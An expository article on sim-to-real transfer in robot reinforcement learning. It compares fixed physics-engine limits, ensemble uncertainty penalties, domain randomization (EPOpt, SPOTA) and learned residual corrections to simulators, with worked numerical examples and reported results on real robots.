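| Effect of new data | None until an engineer changes the settings | Caution relaxes where data accumulate |
| What it misses | Effects missing from the equations | Errors that all the networks share |
| Guarantee | A limit on particular speeds or forces | A lower bound on real return, if the penalty covers the model's error |
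| What needs tuning | Several physical limits | λ and the uncertainty measure |

Sims and Cheney's team both found their simulators' weak spots because evolution had exploited them. Lehman and colleagues call this unintended debugging, and it works well when someone watches the result and the exploit is absurd. A robot that gets 10% more push from each step than it should would be much harder to notice. Disagreement among learned models can identify a suspicious movement before any policy depends on it, even if nobody knows what the error is.

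A fixed limit is less selective than a penalty based on ensemble disagreement. A joint speed limit that blocks a harmful twitch also blocks a fast stride that the real motors could manage. But a fixed limit works without detecting the error. A cap on push-out speed applies even in states that no engineer anticipated, and even when every network in an ensemble would agree on a wrong prediction. This makes the cap more dependable than disagreement for errors that a simple physical limit can contain.

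Neither the cap nor more solver iterations will help with effects that the engine leaves out. If a real motor weakens as it heats up and the simulated one doesn't, solving the contact equations more precisely won't correct the difference. An engineer can lower the torque limit to leave a margin, but has to guess how large it should be. A model trained on real data can learn the weakening if the log includes hot motors and the model has an input that indicates temperature.

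Hand-set caps and uncertainty penalties both guarantee less than they appear to. Capping push-out speed at 0.5 meters per second limits what the policy gains from one correction, but the policy can trigger a correction on every stride by stamping, so the cap does not usefully limit the total return. MOPO's proof does bound the return, but it requires an error estimate that nobody has.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, in finite environments, nearly every imperfect model ranks some policies in the wrong order. Its definition of exploitation compares any two sets of dynamics, whether learned by an algorithm or written by an engineer, so the theorem also covers physics engines under the same assumption. Changing an engine's settings produces another imperfect engine, so the theorem still applies, which fits Punch's experience with the carbon atoms.

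An engineer who changes these settings alters the dynamics and leaves the reward alone, as RAMBO does. But RAMBO changes its model specifically to lower the current policy's value. Without that targeting, an engineer's change can make some behaviors look better than they should, as lower friction does for sliding.

A physics engine has more settings to tune than λ, but many of them have a physical meaning. An engineer can read a torque limit off a data sheet and measure friction by tilting a board until the foot slips, but can't measure λ that way. A λ that is too large also affects the whole task, as when the real ANYmal D stood still, while a low push-out cap affects only bodies that overlap. The cap's best value still depends on the task, as the hopping example shows, and finding the right combination of settings can take much trial and error.

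### The case for learned models, and the reply

Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that learned models can replace engineered simulators for much of robot learning. Building a fast, accurate simulator takes a lot of work and may be impossible for tasks with complicated contacts. Engineers usually compensate by randomizing the simulator's settings during training, but it is tedious to find a range wide enough for the policy to work on the real robot and narrow enough to keep it from becoming too cautious.

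A learned ensemble avoids much of this work. It runs quickly and in parallel, and the randomness in its predictions comes from measurements of the real robot instead of an engineer's guess. As the robot collects data, the region where the ensemble is reliable typically grows, so the simulator improves without anyone rewriting its equations. In the Mini Wheelbot racing project, the ensemble computed the motion and MuJoCo was used only to render it.

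The Mini Wheelbot's controlled wheel slip supports this argument, but the argument depends on the robot being able to collect the data it needs. A small robot can fall over many times while it learns to race. For a large humanoid, each fall could mean an expensive repair, and a car could crash.

Engineered simulators have an advantage here because they can generate risky experience that real logs lack, without damaging hardware. Li, Krause and Hutter relied on this for ANYmal D, whose best policy learned mostly from simulated data.

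A physics engine can predict a fall that nobody has recorded because its equations include gravity and the robot's mass, but a model trained only on the log of slow walking can't. The predictions in the model's ensemble might differ for the lurch, which would discourage the policy from lurching but wouldn't teach it how to catch itself when it stumbles.

Simulated data also contain the engine's errors, which matter more for some movements than others. For a fall, the data mainly need to show that the robot ends up on the ground, which a rough contact model will usually get right. A hopping policy depends on the exact speed of the foot as it leaves the floor, and an error of 1 or 2 meters per second could change which gait looks best. This suggests using the engine for falls and other events with obvious outcomes, and real measurements for movements whose reward depends on the details of contact.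 But an engineer can't use a disagreement penalty to sort simulated transitions into these two groups unless the engine supplies some estimate of its own error.

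## Can a physics engine penalize its own uncertainty?

A physics engine predicts one next state for each state and action but doesn't estimate how wrong that prediction might be. Engineers can estimate this error by trying a few behaviors on the real robot, by running many versions of the engine with different settings, or by adding learned corrections and measuring how much they disagree. At least one robot project from 2026 subtracts such disagreement from the reward. But each estimate covers only some of the engine's errors, and an engineer usually has to choose which errors to cover.

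### Predicting the gap from a few robot trials

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) studied a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers and was scored by the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds. An evolutionary search in the physics engine Bullet found gaits that averaged 1,294 millimeters in simulation but 411 millimeters on the real robot.

With only two numbers to vary, they could map the whole space of gaits, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. Still, many gaits covered more than 900 millimeters in both, so the engine was accurate for part of the space. Their *transferability approach* tries to keep the search in that part:

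1. Run a gait on the real robot and measure how far its path departs from the simulated one.
2. Use all the trials so far to predict this gap for untested gaits. The predictor looks at the distance covered in simulation, the average height of the body and the final heading.
3. Search for gaits with a high simulated score and a small predicted gap, treating these as two separate goals.
4. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the robot and update the predictor.
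5. At the end, take the highest-scoring gait whose predicted accuracy is above a chosen threshold.

The predictor averages the measured gaps, giving more weight to gaits similar to the new one. Suppose a walk had a gap of 5 centimeters and a hop had a gap of 90. If the weights are inversely proportional to the square of the distance, a new gait that is three times as far from the hop as from the walk gets a predicted gap of (5 + 90/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 13.5 centimeters.

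Like HaWMPO's hallucination score, this predictor learns from actual errors, and its task is easier than modeling the dynamics. Mouret and colleagues point out that simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on body height would flag those gaits.

With about 10 robot trials, the approach found better real gaits than any alternative tested, including a search run entirely on the robot with 20 trials. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the resulting gaits covered 1.19 meters in simulation and 1.09 in reality. The best possible gait covers about 1.5 meters in either, so the approach gave up some speed for a closer match between simulation and reality.

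Ensemble disagreement usually rises when a gait is new, but novelty alone doesn't raise the predicted gap. For a gait far from every trial, the weighted average approaches the plain average of the measured gaps, which may be too small. The robot also has to perform some bad gaits, and a neural network policy has far more than two parameters.

### Many simulators instead of one

In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi used a method that needs no robot trials. He added noise to the badly modeled parts of a simulator so that evolved controllers couldn't rely on them. *Domain randomization* extends this by drawing the simulator's settings at random during training.

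In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized the appearance of simulated scenes but not the physics. They hoped that, with enough variety, the real world would look like one more variation. A detector trained only on these images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters.

For robot control, engineers randomize physical settings such as mass and friction. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) lists a 2018 project by Peng and colleagues among those that transferred policies to real robots this way without real training data. Peng and colleagues gave their policies a memory, which can help a policy infer the current settings from what has happened so far.

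The usual objective, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes it, is the average return across the simulators:

maximize over policies the average over settings ξ of η_ξ(π)

where η_ξ(π) is the return of policy π in the simulator with settings ξ. This is the Bayesian objective that NEUBAY uses, with simulators in place of learned networks.

An average can hide a disaster. Suppose an engineer tests three gaits in five simulators, ordered from the grippiest floor to the most slippery:

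| Gait | Returns | Average | Worst 20% | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 100, 95, 90, 85, 10 | 76 | 10 | 42.6 |
| Slow walk | 62, 61, 60, 59, 58 | 60 | 58 | 58.6 |
| Sliding walk | 60, 60, 60, 60, 160 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The trot has a higher average return than the slow walk, even though the trot falls on the slipperiest floor. The slow walk ranks higher when we compare them by the worst 20% of returns, which here is the single lowest return, or by the average minus the standard deviation, which works like an uncertainty penalty with λ = 1.

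The last two criteria rank the sliding walk differently. It never earns less than 60 and does very well on ice, so it ranks first on both the average and the worst 20%. But it ranks last on the standard deviation criterion, because unexpectedly good results also raise the standard deviation.

An engineer could also compute a penalty at every step by running the same state and action through all five simulators and measuring the spread of the next states. This would resemble ensemble disagreement, which arises among learned networks where data are scarce, but the spread would come from the parameter ranges the engineer chose. Doubling the range for friction would increase the penalty even if someone had already measured the floor's friction.

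### Training on the worst simulators

In each round of training, *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) samples 240 versions of the simulator, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy on only the lowest-scoring fraction ε of these rollouts. With ε = 1 this is ordinary domain randomization, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst-case objective of a robust MDP.

Using only bad rollouts from the start made learning unstable, probably because the policy saw too few examples of success. The algorithm therefore uses all rollouts for the first 100 rounds and switches to the chosen ε for the next 100.

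Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on Hopper, varying the torso's mass, the ground friction, and the damping and inertia of the joints. The table gives returns across a grid of settings:

| Training data | Average return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with typical settings | 1,710 | 414 |
| Many simulators, all rollouts | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 |
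| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Using many simulators produced most of the gain in the average. Concentrating on the worst 10% then doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the average by only 5%. Concentrating on the worst 5% instead lowered both figures, so this form of pessimism can also be too strong.

The range of settings can also narrow as data arrive. After each episode in the target environment, EPOpt gives more weight to settings that make the observed motion more likely. In one test, EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes even though the true mass and friction were far from the initial guess. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimate that a model-free method would need more than 20,000 episodes.

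All of these targets were other versions of the same MuJoCo simulation, so the results show robustness to wrong settings but not to wrong physics. The updating step takes more computation as the number of settings grows, and it works poorly if the initial distribution assigns almost no probability to the true values.

### How much of the score is overfitting?

A policy trained on a handful of random simulators can exploit the peculiarities of that handful. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*. For n sampled simulators, it is

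bias = average of (best score on the n simulators) − best average score over the whole range

where the first average is over different samples of n. The bias is never negative, for the same reason that the best-looking of 1,000 equal gaits appears faster than it is. It shrinks as n grows, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require the best policy for infinitely many simulators.

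Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates it by retraining:

1. Train a candidate policy on a few simulators, starting with five.
2. Make 20 copies of the candidate and train each one further on newly sampled simulators.
3. Compare each copy with the candidate on the copy's own simulators, using the same starting states and noise.
4. Average the differences and calculate an upper 95% confidence limit.
5. Stop if the limit is below a threshold. Otherwise, repeat with more simulators.

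If a copy scores 900 on its new simulator and the candidate scores 860 there, the candidate trails by 40. The gap would probably be much larger if the candidate had exploited its first five simulators.

On average, this difference equals the bias plus the amount by which the candidate falls short of the best policy for the whole range. Neither term can be negative, so a small total means both are small. This assumes each copy becomes the best possible policy for its simulators. If the extra training goes badly, the difference is too small and SPOTA stops too soon.

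Muratore and colleagues tried SPOTA on two real machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball centered and a cart that balances a pole. Rewards were at most 1 per step, and simulated runs lasted up to 2,000 or 2,500 steps. Training stopped with confidence limits of 46 for the plate and 55 for the cart. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks there but failed in 38 of 40 real trials on the plate and all 10 on the cart.

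Both SPOTA and EPOpt transferred to the real machines in most cases. This is good evidence for randomization, but weaker evidence for SPOTA's stopping rule, which EPOpt doesn't have. The rule also takes a lot of computation, since every round trains 21 policies to produce one.

SPOTA doesn't measure the whole gap between simulation and reality. If η̂_n is a policy's average return on its training simulators and η_range its average over the full range, then

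η̂_n − η = (η̂_n − η_range) + (η_range − η)

SPOTA addresses the first bracket. The second is the difference between the range of simulators and the real machine, which retraining in simulation cannot reveal.

### A physics engine with a learned correction

Real data can reduce that second difference. Several recent methods keep the physics engine and fit a neural network to its errors. *World Translation* (2026) divides them into methods that change the engine's output and methods that change its input:

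next state = f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)

next state = f_sim(s, a + g(s, a))

Here f_sim is the engine and g is the learned correction. *ASAP* (2025) corrects the input. In tests that included a Unitree G1 humanoid, it cut errors in following recorded motions by up to 52.7% when policies moved from simulation to reality. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) handles environments that are hard to describe with a short list of numbers. It first learns a latent model of the simulator, then corrects that model with real data.

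A hybrid of this kind could help with the stamping foot. When a model trains on simulated stamps, its networks learn to agree on the false launch, so a disagreement penalty misses it. The hybrid's correction networks train only on the differences between the engine's predictions and real measurements, so simulated stamps can't make them agree.

Suppose the engine predicts a launch at 1.8 meters per second from a stamp, and the real log contains only gentle landings. Five correction networks might change that speed by 0, −0.4, −0.9, −1.4 and −1.8. Their average is −0.9 and their standard deviation is 0.65, so with λ = 2 the penalized reward is 1.8 − 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4, and stamping no longer earns a positive reward. But if the engine is accurate for gentle landings, all five networks learn corrections near zero. They may also predict corrections near zero for the stamp, and then the penalty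 vanishes and the false reward remains.

Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, do apply a penalty. Their robot is a four-jointed arm driven by air-filled artificial muscles, which are very hard to describe with equations. MuJoCo computes the motion of the arm and the objects around it. In place of a muscle model, a network trained on 1.4 hours of real movement turns control signals and recent joint positions into torques.

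They trained five such networks and used a randomly chosen one at each simulated step. The reward loses

0.025 × (sum over the four joints of the standard deviation of the predicted torques)

The policies trained entirely in this simulator, then ran on the real arm, where they reached for targets, caught a ball on a string in a cup and returned table tennis balls. Over 100 trials per task, removing the penalty made table tennis worse but had mixed effects on the other two tasks. Schneider and colleagues suspect their data covered the arm's movements well enough to leave little epistemic uncertainty. In reaching tests with less data, success fell more steeply with a single network than with an ensemble, though the random switching may explain this as much as the penalty does.

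The reward also included a simpler, hand-set penalty on abrupt changes in the control signal. This helped more consistently, and weakening it hurt performance on all three tasks. The training movements were smooth, so jerky ones took the networks outside their data. By discouraging jerky movements, the fixed penalty partly served the same purpose as an uncertainty penalty.

In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add a fixed correction to the engine without penalizing uncertainty about that correction. They recorded a G1 robot walking for 6.5 minutes, replayed the commands in MuJoCo, and trained small networks to adjust the commands until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. Each replay lasted 0.48 seconds and had to start with the right contact forces. Raising the simulated robot by 2 millimeters roughly halved the force under its feet, so a small error in the starting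 height could have led the networks to correct the wrong thing.

They then froze the networks and trained new policies in the corrected simulator. On the real robot, running took 20% less torque, and the error in pushing with a commanded force fell by 43%. Jumping gave the clearest sign of exploitation. Policies that imitated a recorded jump worked on the robot whether or not they were trained with the correction. After further training for height, the policy from the uncorrected simulator failed on landing, while the one from the corrected simulator jumped higher and landed stably.

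The uncorrected policies had that failure even though they had trained with extra randomization of the robot's own properties. Fey and colleagues say the failure is consistent with the policy exploiting errors in the motor model, though they didn't isolate the cause.

Six and a half minutes of walking data may be enough because each correction network takes only one joint's recent speed and tracking error as input. A knee may pass through similar values in walking and running, even when the whole body's motion is new. In simulated tests, adding five minutes of running data brought little further benefit. The physics engine still computes gravity, contact and the motion of the body, so there are fewer ways for the network to make large errors.

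### Errors that nobody thought to vary

This randomization might not expose the stamping foot. Suppose an engineer trains the hopping policy in five simulators with different masses and friction coefficients. If a hard stamp launches the foot at 1.8 meters per second in all of them, the average and the worst case are both 1.8, and the standard deviation is zero. SPOTA's retrained copies wouldn't reveal the error either, because their new simulators contain it too. Varying the cap on push-out speed would make the simulators' results differ, but the engineer would first have to suspect a problem there.

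Randomizing one setting can sometimes protect against errors in another. When Rajeswaran and colleagues held the torso's mass fixed and varied only the other three settings, the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass varied too. MuJoCo can represent a heavier torso, however, whereas Muratore and colleagues' simulator left out wear on a plastic gear in their cart. That wear was the suspected reason all the policies had more trouble on the real cart than on the plate.

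Learned corrections have similar blind spots. Fey and colleagues' networks have no input for motor temperature, so they can't represent a motor that weakens as it heats up. The muscle-driven arm changes slowly as its tendons stretch, so five networks trained on last month's data could make matching torque predictions that are out of date. Real trials, as in the transferability approach, can reveal an error nobody has named, but only if it appears during the trial, so a 10-second test would miss a gait that overheats the motors after five minutes.
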